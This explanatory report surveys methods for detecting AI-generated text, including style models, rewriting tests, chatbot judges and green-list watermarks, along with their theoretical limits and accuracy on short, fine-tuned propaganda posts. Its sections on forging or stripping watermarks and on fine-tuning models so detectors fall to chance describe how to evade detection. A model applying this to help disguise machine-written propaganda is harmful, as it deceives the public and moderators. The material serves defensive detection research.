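The similarity is 1 if multiplying every number in one list by the same positive number gives the other list. With only two numbers per text, an average of (0.9, 0.3) has a similarity of 1 with a text scored (3, 1) and 0.6 with a text scored (1, 3), so the first text is more likely to come from the same model as the texts in the average. Real style models use hundreds of numbers.

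Most earlier style models needed training texts labelled by author. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026) trained one without these labels in *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion*. They used a language model to paraphrase posts by 63,184 Reddit users, then trained another model to reconstruct each original from the paraphrase, a fixed representation of the original's meaning, and a representation of its style that could change during training. The paraphrase and the meaning representation already supply the meaning, so the style representation improves the reconstruction mainly by recording what the paraphrase removed, such as punctuation and word choice.

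They tested the result on text from nine language models, using a version of AUROC that counts only thresholds with a false-positive rate of at most 1%. Guessing scores 50 on this scale and a perfect detector scores 100.

| Detector | Examples of the target model's text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks, as in GLTR | None | 50 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | None | 65 |
| Binoculars | None | 69 |
| New style model | 1 | 69 |
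| Best earlier style model | 5 | 89 |
| New style model | 5 | 96 |

The comparison favours the style models, because their examples came from the same language model and the same kind of source as the texts they had to find. An investigator who already has five posts from a suspected campaign may have such examples, but a moderator searching a whole platform usually doesn't. Rivera Soto and colleagues also built a version that needs no examples from the target model. They assumed that human styles vary more than machine styles, so they trained it to place machine texts near a central point, and it treats texts far from that point as human.

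### Rewriting a text

RAIDAR, a method from 2024, has a language model rewrite a text and measures how much the text changes. Models tend to change machine text less than human text, because machine text already consists largely of words a model would choose. The method needs only the rewritten text from the model, so it works with commercial chatbots that don't provide word probabilities.

The usual measure of change is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer text makes the results comparable:

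change = edit distance / length of the longer text

If a person writes "The library shuts early Friday", a chatbot might rewrite it as "The library will close early on Friday". That takes one substitution and two insertions, so the change is 3/7, or 43%. If the chatbot receives "The library will close early on Friday" and changes only "on" to "this", the change is 1/7, or 14%. A small classifier can combine these measurements from several rewriting instructions and learn where to set the threshold.

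Carefully edited human prose may also need few changes, so this method, like perplexity, can mistake it for machine-generated text. It also takes more computation, because a model must generate at least one new text for every text checked. Researchers have nevertheless applied it to a Russian campaign.

### Asking a chatbot

Anyone can paste a text into a chatbot and ask whether AI wrote it. A language model has no record of what it wrote in other conversations, so its answer is a guess based on the text and on what it learned about machine writing in training.

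A program can compute a score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of the answer. If they are 0.3 and 0.1, the score is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 0.75. This doesn't mean there is a 75% chance that a machine wrote the text, so the user has to try the question on texts of known origin to find a suitable threshold, and repeat the test after changing the question or the model.

The chatbot can also give reasons, such as a contradiction or an overused phrase, and a moderator can check whether these are in the text. But a plausible explanation doesn't prove that the answer is right, and the listed features may have had little effect on the answer.

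### Watermarks

Other detectors look for differences that generation leaves by accident. A watermark is a pattern that the generator's operator adds on purpose. In the green-list scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the program does the following before choosing each token:

1. It combines a secret key with one or more of the preceding tokens to produce a number that looks random.
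2. It uses this number to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The division changes as the preceding tokens change.
3. It multiplies the probability of every green token by the same factor, e^δ, rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and picks a token as usual.

With δ = 2, the factor is about 7.4. If "useful" and "helpful" each have a probability of 0.5 and only "useful" is green, its probability rises to 0.88. But if the one correct word has a probability of 0.999 and is red, its probability falls only to 0.993. The watermark therefore mainly affects the choices that matter least, and it is weaker in a text with few of them.

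To check a text, a program with the key recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the language model itself, only the key and the rules for dividing text into tokens. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, a text of T tokens by someone without the key should contain about γT green tokens. The z-score measures how far the actual number, g, exceeds this, in standard deviations:

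z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Puccetti gives an example in which half the vocabulary is green. A text without a watermark has 51 green tokens out of 91, so z is 1.15. A watermarked text has 72 out of 100, so z is (72 − 50) / 5, or 4.4. A score that high would occur by chance in about one in 185,000 texts. With a threshold of 4, the false-positive rate is about 0.003%, so the detector would wrongly flag about 31 of the 990,000 human posts in the earlier example, compared with 9,900 at a rate of 1%.

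Short posts rarely contain enough evidence to pass such a strict threshold. A 20-token post would need 19 green tokens. If each token in a marked post has a 72% chance of being green, only about 1% of marked posts of that length would have that many. But an investigator who already suspects a group of accounts can pool their posts. The 300 bus posts, at 20 tokens each, contain 6,000 tokens. If 72% are green, z is 34, as long as the posts don't just repeat the same phrases.

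Google's SynthID-Text uses several lists for each token. In the three-list version Puccetti describes, it first draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities. The first list reduces them to four, the second to two and the third to one. Anthropic uses a version of this method for Claude and says it changes only the source of randomness in the choice between words, with no practical effect on quality.

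### What a watermark can't establish

A watermark shows that a particular company's model probably processed a text, not that the model composed it. Claude's watermark is the same whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it, and Claude's translations carry it too. The absence of a watermark proves even less, because the text may be too short, someone may have rewritten it, or it may come from a model that uses a different key or no watermark.

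Attackers can also forge watermarks. Puccetti describes research in which attackers sent many requests to a watermarked model, worked out enough of the watermark's pattern to imitate it, and could then make other text appear to come from that model. Another method is to change a few words in a watermarked text, perhaps reversing its meaning, while leaving most of the pattern in place. This is easier when the watermark survives more editing.

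The biggest limitation of watermarking for detecting propaganda is that whoever runs the generator has to cooperate. The green-list program adjusts the model's probabilities after the model calculates them and isn't part of the model's parameters, so an operator who downloads an open-weight model can run it without that program.

Developers can instead try to put a mark in the model's parameters. In one method, they include watermarked text in the training data, and the model learns to reproduce the pattern. Puccetti cites a study in which marking 5% of the training data made the pattern statistically detectable, and another in which 1% was enough. Detecting such marks reliably generally requires longer texts, and further fine-tuning can remove them. A propagandist who fine-tunes a model to sound like a particular forum might therefore weaken the mark without trying to.

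A company can also keep a copy of everything its model writes and search the copies for a suspicious text. This requires the same cooperation and raises privacy problems. Signed metadata, a record of origin attached to a file, works for documents and images but is lost when someone copies the text into a post.

### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as AI-generated or manipulated. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Puccetti concludes that no existing method for text fully meets all these requirements.

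The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Providers of systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The duty also covers providers outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU. It doesn't cover source code or standard editing, such as correcting grammar. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

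The law doesn't prescribe a technique, but a voluntary code of practice sets out ways to comply. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft have agreed to the new rules. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company had added text watermarks to its current models and many older ones by 3 December, and applied them worldwide. Its watermark detector was still available only to eligible organisations, including regulators, news media, fact-checkers and independent researchers.

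Organisations and professionals who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest have a separate duty to label it visibly, unless it has undergone human review or editorial control. The European Commission says a spelling check doesn't count as review. The firm with the 300 bus posts might therefore have to label them, but it is hiding its role behind invented names and has little reason to comply. If it used Claude, a watermark could help show that a machine wrote the posts, but it would not identify the firm, because the mark contains no information about the user.

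## Does detection get harder as language models improve?

In theory, detection gets harder as models write more like people, and no detector could recognise a perfect imitation. In practice, detectors have become much better since 2023 at recognising chatbots' default writing. The best ones now catch nearly all full-length machine texts and flag almost no human ones, largely because chatbots still have a recognisable style.

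### A limit on every detector

The theory starts from total variation distance (TV), which measures how much two sources of text differ. Take any group of texts, such as all posts that contain a comma. A person's next post falls into that group with one probability, and a model's next post with another. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities for any possible group E:

TV = max |P_machine(E) − P_human(E)|

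Total variation distance (TV) is 0 if people and the model are equally likely to write any given text, and 1 if no text could come from both. If 60% of a model's posts contain a comma, compared with 50% of human posts, and the posts differ in no other way, TV is 0.1.

The texts that a detector flags are also a group, so its true-positive and false-positive rates can't differ by more than TV:

true-positive rate ≤ false-positive rate + TV

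Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on AUROC, which equals the average true-positive rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1. Averaging the right-hand side, with the true-positive rate capped at 1, gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The table shows what the limits allow. Its last column gives the smallest possible share of errors when half the texts are human-written, using a related formula, (1 − TV) / 2, from *Uncertainty in Authorship* (Ganie, 2025).

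| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate | Smallest share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% | 5% |

A detector can catch 90% of machine texts with a 1% false-positive rate only if the total variation distance between human and machine text is at least 0.89, which means the two hardly overlap. Real detectors can perform well below the limit this distance sets, because nobody knows the true probabilities. Watermarking deliberately increases the distance, so the limit matters much less for watermarked text.

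### Do better models come closer to human text?

The limit is a mathematical fact, but it is uncertain whether better models have a lower TV. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that they do, and Ganie gives the usual argument for this assumption. Training adjusts a language model to match the probabilities of human text, so a large enough model with enough data should eventually match them, and detection should then become impossible.

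Sadasivan and colleagues supported the assumption with two experiments. In the first, they generated sequences of three made-up tokens from random rules and trained small neural networks to imitate them. They could calculate TV exactly in this toy setting, and it fell as the networks got larger.

The second experiment used real text and four sizes of GPT-2. There are too many possible texts to estimate a probability for each, so the researchers sorted all tokens into five groups and replaced each token with the name of its group. The estimated TV between GPT-2's output and human web text was lower for the larger models. Grouping tokens can hide differences between two sources but can't create any, so the true distances may be much larger than the estimates.

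All the models in these experiments were trained only to predict text, with no post-training, so the experiments provide little evidence about the chatbots that most people use.

### Using many texts from one source

An investigator often has more than one text to judge. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a social media account with many posts, all written by a person or all by a machine. If TV for a single post is even slightly above zero, TV for a collection of *n* independent posts approaches 1 as *n* grows. With enough posts, the best possible detector can therefore be as accurate as its user wants. For this reason, the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) calls the conclusion drawn from single texts pessimistic.

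The number of posts required for a given AUROC grows roughly in proportion to

(1 / TV²) × log(1 / (1 − AUROC))

Halving TV therefore makes the investigator collect about four times as many posts.

In the comma example, a detector that saw one post could have an AUROC of at most 0.595. Suppose it can count commas over a whole account instead, and its user accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction. The number of posts it needs is

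n = [1.645 × (√(0.5 × 0.5) + √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 265

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a bell curve. Among 265 posts, a human account would have about 133 with a comma and a machine account 159. A threshold near 146 would separate most accounts correctly.

With 530 posts, both error rates would fall to about 1%. If a better model used commas in 55% of its posts, the investigator would need about 1,080 posts to keep both error rates at 5%. Under this theory, detection requires more posts as models improve, and it becomes impossible only if the imitation is perfect.

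Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on real text, and AUROC rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9 as they gave detectors longer passages by GPT-3.5. In another test, giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the scores follow bell curves, adding two independent scores would raise AUROC to only about 0.81, so something else in the set-up may have helped. For short posts, *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) recommends joining several posts by one author before running a detector.

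### When posts are not independent

The figure of 265 assumes that each post provides new evidence. An account that publishes every message in five nearly identical versions has only 53 independent posts among its 265, which would raise the error rates from 5% to about 23%. In a second theorem, Chakraborty and colleagues proved that the number of texts required rises with the size of each group of related texts and with how closely they are related.

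Differences between people cause errors that reading more posts doesn't remove. The 50% in the example is an average, and some residents will habitually use commas in 60% of their posts, as the machine does. Reading more posts by such a person only gives a more precise measure of that habit. A detector can reduce these errors by combining many cues, since few people will resemble the model in all of them.

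The investigator also has to know which posts belong together. The 300 bus posts appeared under 300 different names, so an investigator would need another reason to connect the accounts before pooling the posts. The method doesn't work on a single post by an unknown author.

### Newer writers and newer detectors

Progress in language models affects both the generation and the detection of machine text, because a chatbot can also act as a detector. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects by having 15 models each write 1,000 texts, mostly of 150 to 300 words. Every model then judged whether a person or a machine had written each of these texts and each of 1,000 human ones.

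The models were sorted into three generations: those from 2023 and early 2024, such as GPT-3.5; those from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o; and those from 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

| Models acting as detectors | Missed texts by 2023–24 models | Missed texts by 2024–25 models | Missed texts by 2026 models | Human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 84.1% | 83.3% | 81.9% | 13.0% |
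| 2024–25 | 39.9% | 39.6% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| 2026 | 7.2% | 6.1% | 13.4% | 3.6% |

The bottom row partly supports the theory, since the newest detectors missed about twice as many texts from the newest generators as from older ones. But detectors improved faster than generators. Across three generations, the share of texts that detectors missed from generators of the same period fell from 84.1% to 39.6% and then to 13.4%.

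These chatbots would still be poor moderators, at least with the simple question that Yuan and colleagues asked. In the earlier example of one million posts, 10,000 of them by machines, the average 2026 model would correctly flag 8,660 machine posts and wrongly flag 35,640 human ones. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did far better, with an accuracy of 99.2%.

In 2019, Grover was the best detector of its own writing, but the 15 chatbots showed no such pattern. Four were significantly better at recognising their own texts than those of other models from the same generation, and three were significantly worse. A defender therefore doesn't seem to need the propagandist's own model, at least when that model writes in its usual way.

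Detection also depends on the kinds of text a detector was trained on or designed for. In *LLMTrace* (2025), a trained classifier did better on newer models than on older ones, probably because its training data contained more text like theirs. But a new kind of model can make detection harder. Diffusion models refine a whole passage in several steps instead of writing it from left to right. In early experiments for *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025), detectors designed for ordinary language models missed far more of the diffusion models' output.

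### The best detectors in late 2026

The largest recent test is *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 1 December 2026), which used 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including news, fiction, student essays and peer reviews. The researchers gave leading chatbots one document at a time, without web access or example texts, and asked who wrote the prose (the wording) and who came up with the ideas (what the text says, such as its claims and events).

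Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the texts whose prose and ideas both came from a machine. Of 9,687 English texts that the researchers trusted were written by humans, Carbon wrongly flagged one (about 0.01%) and Pangram none.

With so few errors, the true rates remain uncertain. A detector that made no errors in 9,687 texts could still have an error rate of up to about 0.03%. Even at that rate, a detector that caught 97% of the machine posts in the example of one million would correctly flag 9,700 posts and wrongly flag about 300. But the documents averaged 751 words, so nobody should expect the same results from 20-word posts. The researchers had also removed human texts whose origin they doubted, including all non-English texts, which machine translation might have affected.

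One author works at Pangram and another at Google DeepMind, and both companies supported the research with awards. Two other studies found similarly low error rates. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Pangram 4 flagged only two of 20,100 older web pages used as a control, while a freely available detector flagged 1,593. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 by recent models, including Reddit posts and news articles. Detection is harder in languages other than English, where Pangram 4 caught only 71% of the machine texts in the web study's benchmarks.

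Desai and colleagues gave 72 models released since July 2024 the same 860 documents. They counted how often each model correctly identified whether a human or a machine wrote the prose and whether a human or a machine supplied the ideas, giving equal weight to the four possible combinations. Guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o (2024) scored 27%, GPT-5.2 (2025) scored 59%, and Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) scored 91%. Because the documents stayed the same, this rise shows that newer models are better detectors, but not whether their own writing is easier or harder to detect.

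The next table gives results on the same 860 documents for the question about prose alone:

| Detector | All human | Machine ideas, human prose | All machine | Human ideas, machine prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 100% | 96.5% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.6% | 100% | 96.5% | 78.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | 98.7% | 76.0% | 95.1% | 61.9% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 100% | 96.0% | 96.5% | Not scored |

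Every chatbot in the table did worst on machine prose with human ideas. This matters for propaganda, because an operator usually decides on the message and leaves the wording to the model. The datasets make this category look harder than it is, however, because they include any human text that a model has edited. The lightest edits in one dataset changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram is designed to ignore such small changes, so the researchers didn't score it on this category.

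The chatbots might have done well because their training data included these public datasets. To check, Desai and colleagues collected 200 stories from after the detectors' training ended, and accuracy fell by at most 3.4% compared with older fiction. They also tested whether the models relied on dates, since a text from 2015 can't come from a chatbot. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes gave this as a reason. But when the researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, none of the three leading models they tested changed more than four of its verdicts on prose, about as many as when it judged the same texts twice.

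A chatbot can also be cheaper than a commercial detector. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram at its standard price.

### Why chatbot prose is still recognisable

The inequality at the start of the theory shows that if a detector catches 97% of machine texts and flags 0.01% of human ones, the total variation distance (TV) between those two collections is at least about 0.97. The maximum is 1, so the gap between human and default machine writing has not closed for texts of this length. Length contributes to the gap, because slight preferences for certain words add up over 751 words just as they do over many posts.

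Post-training can also make a model's writing less like human text. A base model, which hasn't been through post-training, has learned only to continue text as people would. Post-training then rewards answers that people rate as helpful and clear, even if no forum user would write them.

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*. They had a base model and its post-trained version each continue the openings of human-written abstracts, stories, opinion pieces, essays and news articles, and kept only continuations about as long as the human original.

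| Detector | Flagged text by base models | Flagged text by post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 9.2% | 98.5% |
| GPTZero | 2.9% | 84.5% |

Subject, length and model family were the same in both columns, so they can't explain the difference. Anand and colleagues also measured how much of each continuation appeared word for word in a large collection of text from before 2023. Human continuations shared the longest phrases with the collection, base model continuations shared shorter ones, and post-trained model continuations shared the shortest.

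The figures for base models may also be low because commercial detectors are trained mainly on chatbot output and may have seen no base-model text. A detector trained on such text might find more of it. The experiment therefore shows that post-training adds something these detectors can detect, but it doesn't prove that base models write like people.

This style even differs from company to company. Desai and colleagues had 34 models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked other models to name the developer. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the developer of 99.8% of the texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but only 35% of the texts from eight other developers. It mistook nearly all of Kimi K3's texts for Claude's. According to the detectors' explanations, GPT models hedge their claims, Claude has a dry wit and puts spaces around dashes, and Gemini uses many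 adjectives and clichés.

Newer models may also be better detectors because they have processed more machine-written text. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that machines wrote 31% of the text in a filtered sample of the web from August 2026. A model trained on web text like this processes a lot of chatbot prose, much as human experts who write with chatbots every day read a lot of it.

The results above are consistent with the theoretical limit, which applies to any two sources, including an online community and a model trained to imitate it. The results concern models writing in their usual style, which a propagandist can change by fine-tuning.

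### False alarms or real use of AI?

A finding from August 2026 seems to conflict with these low false-positive rates. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero on the abstracts of 642 published papers. Neither flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Of the 336 from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9%, or about 50, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. The share that Pangram flagged also varied by field:

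| Field | Abstracts from 2023 to 2025 that Pangram flagged |
|---|---|
| Chemistry | 2.1% |
| Computer science | 9.6% |
| Political science | 24.1% |
| Theology | 26.6% |

Karr and colleagues don't know which authors had used AI, so they don't call these flags confirmed false positives. But they warn that detectors may penalise certain kinds of prose. Texts with many long or academic words tended to get higher scores, while texts with many numbers and symbols tended to get lower ones. If the detector misclassifies scholarly prose as machine-written, it would wrongly flag theologians more often than chemists.

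The older abstracts are strong evidence against that explanation. Theologians wrote scholarly prose in 2013 too, so if Pangram wrongly flagged 26.6% of such writing, it should have flagged about 20 of the 74 older theology abstracts. It flagged none. Finding no errors in 306 older abstracts suggests a false-positive rate of at most about 1%, which would account for only three of the 50 recent flags. The link between long words and high scores is weak evidence of bias, because the researchers calculated it on a mixture of original abstracts and model-rewritten versions. If models prefer long words, a perfectly accurate detector would show the same link.

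People's own writing may have changed since 2015, perhaps because they now read so much chatbot prose. But such a change would have to be limited to certain kinds of writing. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) used Pangram to check 32,516 reports by financial analysts from 2023 and 2024, and found machine-written passages in only 105, or 0.3%. The comparison is imperfect, since analysts fill their reports with numbers and may work for employers that restrict AI use.

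Most of the 50 flagged abstracts therefore probably did involve AI, though a chatbot didn't necessarily write them from scratch. When Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of the older abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of the results. If a chatbot had edited all the flagged abstracts in this way, it would have edited about 23% of the recent abstracts, including those that Pangram missed. If a chatbot had instead written them from the papers, which Pangram detects about 97% of the time, the share would be about 15%.

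A theologian might also write an abstract in Italian and have a chatbot translate it into English. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), the documentation for Pangram 4.1 lists AI translations as outside the detector's scope. A flag on such an abstract would correctly identify the English wording as machine-generated, but the work would still be the theologian's. Only drafts, editing histories or the authors' own accounts could show how many of the 50 belong in each group.

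The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as machine-written, a question raised in the subtitle of *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025). The answer also affects error rates. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on application essays from before ChatGPT. Both rarely labelled an essay "AI", but their false-positive rates were much higher when the label "mixed" was also counted. A moderator who removes text at any sign of AI would make many more mistakes than the rates for the "AI" label alone suggest.

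As more people use chatbots for ordinary writing, even a correct flag becomes weaker evidence of propaganda. Suppose residents write 9,700 honest posts about the bus lane and use a chatbot to tidy the wording of 15% of them. A perfect origin detector would flag these 1,455 posts along with the firm's 300, so only 17% of the flagged posts would belong to the campaign. If residents used a chatbot on half their posts, that share would fall to 6%.

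## How do detectors fare on short posts written in a target style?

Detectors that recognise nearly all of a chatbot's ordinary writing can be no better than guessing on short posts from a model fine-tuned on real posts. A detector trained on the same model's posts does better, but still misses most of them when set to allow few false positives. The main evidence is a 2025 experiment, which newer tests on social media text partly support.

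### An experiment with fine-tuned models

Dawkins and colleagues tried to produce posts the way a moderately skilled astroturfer would. They started with 11,000 human-written English tweets, 1,000 on each of 11 disputed topics, including abortion, Brexit, climate change and the war in Ukraine. All the tweets predate March 2022, so few if any came from a chatbot.

Four models wrote the 505,159 machine posts: GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and two open-weight Llama models with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters. The researchers used each model as released and also fine-tuned it on either 800 or 2,000 tweets about random subjects, using low-rank adaptation for the Llama models. Fine-tuning took between 10 minutes and about three hours, and cost from 3 cents for the smallest model up to $26 for GPT-4o.

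In the main comparison, the models wrote posts from short descriptions of a topic and a stance. GPT-4o produced these descriptions from the human tweets, so each machine post had a human counterpart with the same subject and opinion, and a detector couldn't succeed just by recognising the subject. If the researchers had found a human tweet by its hashtag, they kept the pair only if the machine post also had such a hashtag.

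They also removed links and mentions of other users, which the fine-tuned models imitated badly, on the assumption that a propagandist could add these separately. This made detection harder, lowering the best detector's accuracy on posts by the fine-tuned GPT-4o from 79.2% to 71.6%.

### Results under ideal and realistic conditions

Under ideal conditions, the defender has the propagandist's model or a large sample of its output. The researchers trained a classifier on usually 6,000 posts from the model it would have to detect and an equal number of human tweets. For detectors based on token probabilities, they scored posts with the generating model where they could and set the threshold on similar posts.

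A real investigator would rarely have any of this, because a propagandist can keep a fine-tuned model private. The realistic test therefore used off-the-shelf detectors, including GPTZero and Binoculars, without adapting them. The table shows their accuracy on a set of posts, half written by people and half generated by models fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets.

| Model that wrote the posts | Trained classifier, before fine-tuning | Trained classifier, after | GPTZero, before fine-tuning | GPTZero, after |
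|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.9% | 71.6% | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.7% | 74.1% | 97.1% | 49.9% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 99.2% | 80.3% | 91.2% | 49.9% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 99.0% | 83.8% | 82.2% | 49.8% |

GPTZero did no better than guessing on any of the fine-tuned models. The other ready-made detectors did little better. Their highest accuracy was 61%, for Binoculars on one of the Llama models. Larger models were harder to detect after fine-tuning, even for the trained classifier. The amount of training text mattered less. For GPT-4o, using 800 tweets instead of 2,000 raised the classifier's accuracy only from 71.6% to 72.3%.

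The results look worse at a false-positive rate of 1%. The trained classifier caught every post by the original GPT-4o but only 12.9% of those by the fine-tuned version. GPTZero's true-positive rate fell from 85.8% for the original to 0.5% for the fine-tuned version, so it was more likely to flag a human post than one by the fine-tuned model. In the earlier example of one million posts, 10,000 of them by machines, GPTZero would correctly flag about 50 posts and wrongly flag 9,900. The trained classifier would correctly flag about 1,290 and also wrongly flag 9,900, so only about 12% of its flags would be right.

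These figures come from models released in 2024 and the detectors available to the researchers at the time. The trained classifier was built on RoBERTa, a fairly small language model from 2019, so 71.6% is not an upper limit on what a detector could achieve.

### What fine-tuning changed

The researchers compared the machine and human posts on dozens of features and calculated an effect size from −1 to 1 for each. The effect size is the share of all possible pairs of one machine post and one human post in which the machine post has more of the feature, minus the share in which it has less. A feature with a value near zero is of little use for telling machine posts from human ones.

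| Feature | GPT-4o as released | GPT-4o after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Emojis | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Length | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Mentions of other users | −0.47 | 0.11 |
| Contractions | 0.39 | −0.02 |
| Links | −0.38 | −0.07 |
| Adverbs | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| Hashtags | 0.26 | −0.29 |
| Capital letters | −0.15 | −0.18 |

An effect size R corresponds to an AUROC of (1 + R) / 2. A program that only counted emojis would therefore have an AUROC of 0.96 on the original GPT-4o's posts and about 0.52 on the fine-tuned model's. This helps explain why the original model's posts were so easy to recognise despite being short.

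After fine-tuning, most of the differences almost disappeared, but the original model's excess of hashtags turned into a shortage. This is probably because many of the human tweets came from searches for particular hashtags, while the tweets used for fine-tuning did not. The figure for contractions may also be misleading, because people often write "cant" without an apostrophe and the program didn't count it.

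Fine-tuning also reduced differences in wording between the models' posts and human tweets, such as the larger Llama model's frequent use of "Can't believe" as an opening. The original models mostly avoided swear words, which appeared in about 3.5% of the human tweets. The fine-tuned models used them about as often as people did, even though the tweets used to train the GPT models had passed OpenAI's content filter.

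These changes suggest that fine-tuning removed much of the chatbot style that models acquire in post-training. That would fit Anand and colleagues' finding that commercial detectors miss most text from models without post-training.

### Training on a similar model

A defender who can't get the propagandist's model could fine-tune a similar one and train a detector on its posts. The researchers tested this by training classifiers on posts from different models and using them to detect posts by a fine-tuned GPT-4o. Accuracy was about 72% when the training posts came from that same model, 69% when they came from a version fine-tuned on 800 tweets, and 68% when they came from a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini. Posts by the original GPT-4o were almost useless as training data, with an accuracy of just over 50%.

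The loss in accuracy was larger for the smallest Llama model. A classifier trained on posts from the version fine-tuned on 800 tweets was right 86.4% of the time, compared with 78.2% for one trained on posts from the version fine-tuned on 2,000.

Dawkins and colleagues conclude that detection isn't feasible without the exact model. Their figures are somewhat more encouraging, because the classifier kept most of its limited ability to detect when they used a related model instead. But the test matched conditions that a real defender would have to guess. All the models were trained on the same collection of tweets and received the same kind of prompt, and the human tweets used to train and test the classifier came from the same sources.

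Related models helped less with detectors based on token probabilities. Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.815 on posts by the smallest fine-tuned Llama model when it used that same model for scoring. The AUROC fell to 0.690 with the version fine-tuned on more tweets and to 0.720 with the original model. The original model was the better substitute in three of four such comparisons. No scoring model gave an AUROC above 0.56 on posts by the fine-tuned GPT-4o, whose probabilities weren't available.

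### Human readers

Fine-tuning could have left odd mistakes that software missed but people would notice. To check, the researchers recruited 250 Americans through an online platform and showed each person 30 tweets on five topics. Half came from people and half from GPT-4o. One group saw GPT-4o tweets from the original model, and the other saw them from the version fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets. The most accurate 5% of participants received a bonus.

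The researchers replaced two of the machine posts with obvious giveaways, such as one that began "As an AI assistant", and excluded the 94 of 250 participants who labelled either one as human. The remaining participants were right 61.2% of the time about the original model and 53.9% of the time about the fine-tuned one, a statistically significant difference. Because the check excluded most careless participants, inattention probably doesn't explain the low scores.

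Participants said they expected machine posts to be formal, neutral and grammatical, with too many emojis and hashtags. These clues helped them identify posts from the original GPT-4o but were misleading for posts from the fine-tuned version.

### Other tests on social media text

Earlier benchmarks for short posts are of little use for this problem. TweepFake (2021) contains tweets by GPT-2 and simpler programs. MultiSocial (2024) is much larger, with 472,097 texts in 22 languages from five platforms, but its seven language models mainly paraphrased existing posts. A propagandist has little reason to do this, and paraphrasing produces a different kind of text. In the experiment by Dawkins and colleagues, the trained classifier was 99.9% accurate on posts that the original GPT-4o wrote from a description, and 94.0% accurate on human tweets that GPT-4o had paraphrased three times.

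*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic test. The researchers prompted two open-weight models, without fine-tuning them, to imitate 6,326 real users of Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages. The models received a description of the user and the discussion the user had replied to, and in half the cases also examples of the user's writing in similar discussions. They then wrote a reply about as long as the real one.

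Ready-made detectors did poorly on short posts imitating a target style, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.70. A classifier trained on similar imitations reached an AUROC of 0.969. It scored at least 0.93 in 16 of the 17 languages, but only 0.73 in Chinese.

Detectors that scored high on one collection of posts often scored much lower on another. A classifier trained on MultiSocial had an AUROC of 0.974 on new texts from that benchmark, but only 0.582 on posts by real AI-powered bots from Twitter. OSM-Det, a published detector for social media, scored 0.999 on its own benchmark and 0.620 on the same bots. The classifiers trained on imitations scored higher on the bots, at 0.71 to 0.72, but this was still far below their scores on text like their training data.

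### Judging accounts instead of posts

Detection improves a great deal when a detector can use several posts from one account. Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged the scores of all of each user's messages. One of their classifiers had an AUROC of 0.720 on single posts by the Twitter bots and 0.989 on whole accounts. With only 20 messages per account, it reached about 0.97.

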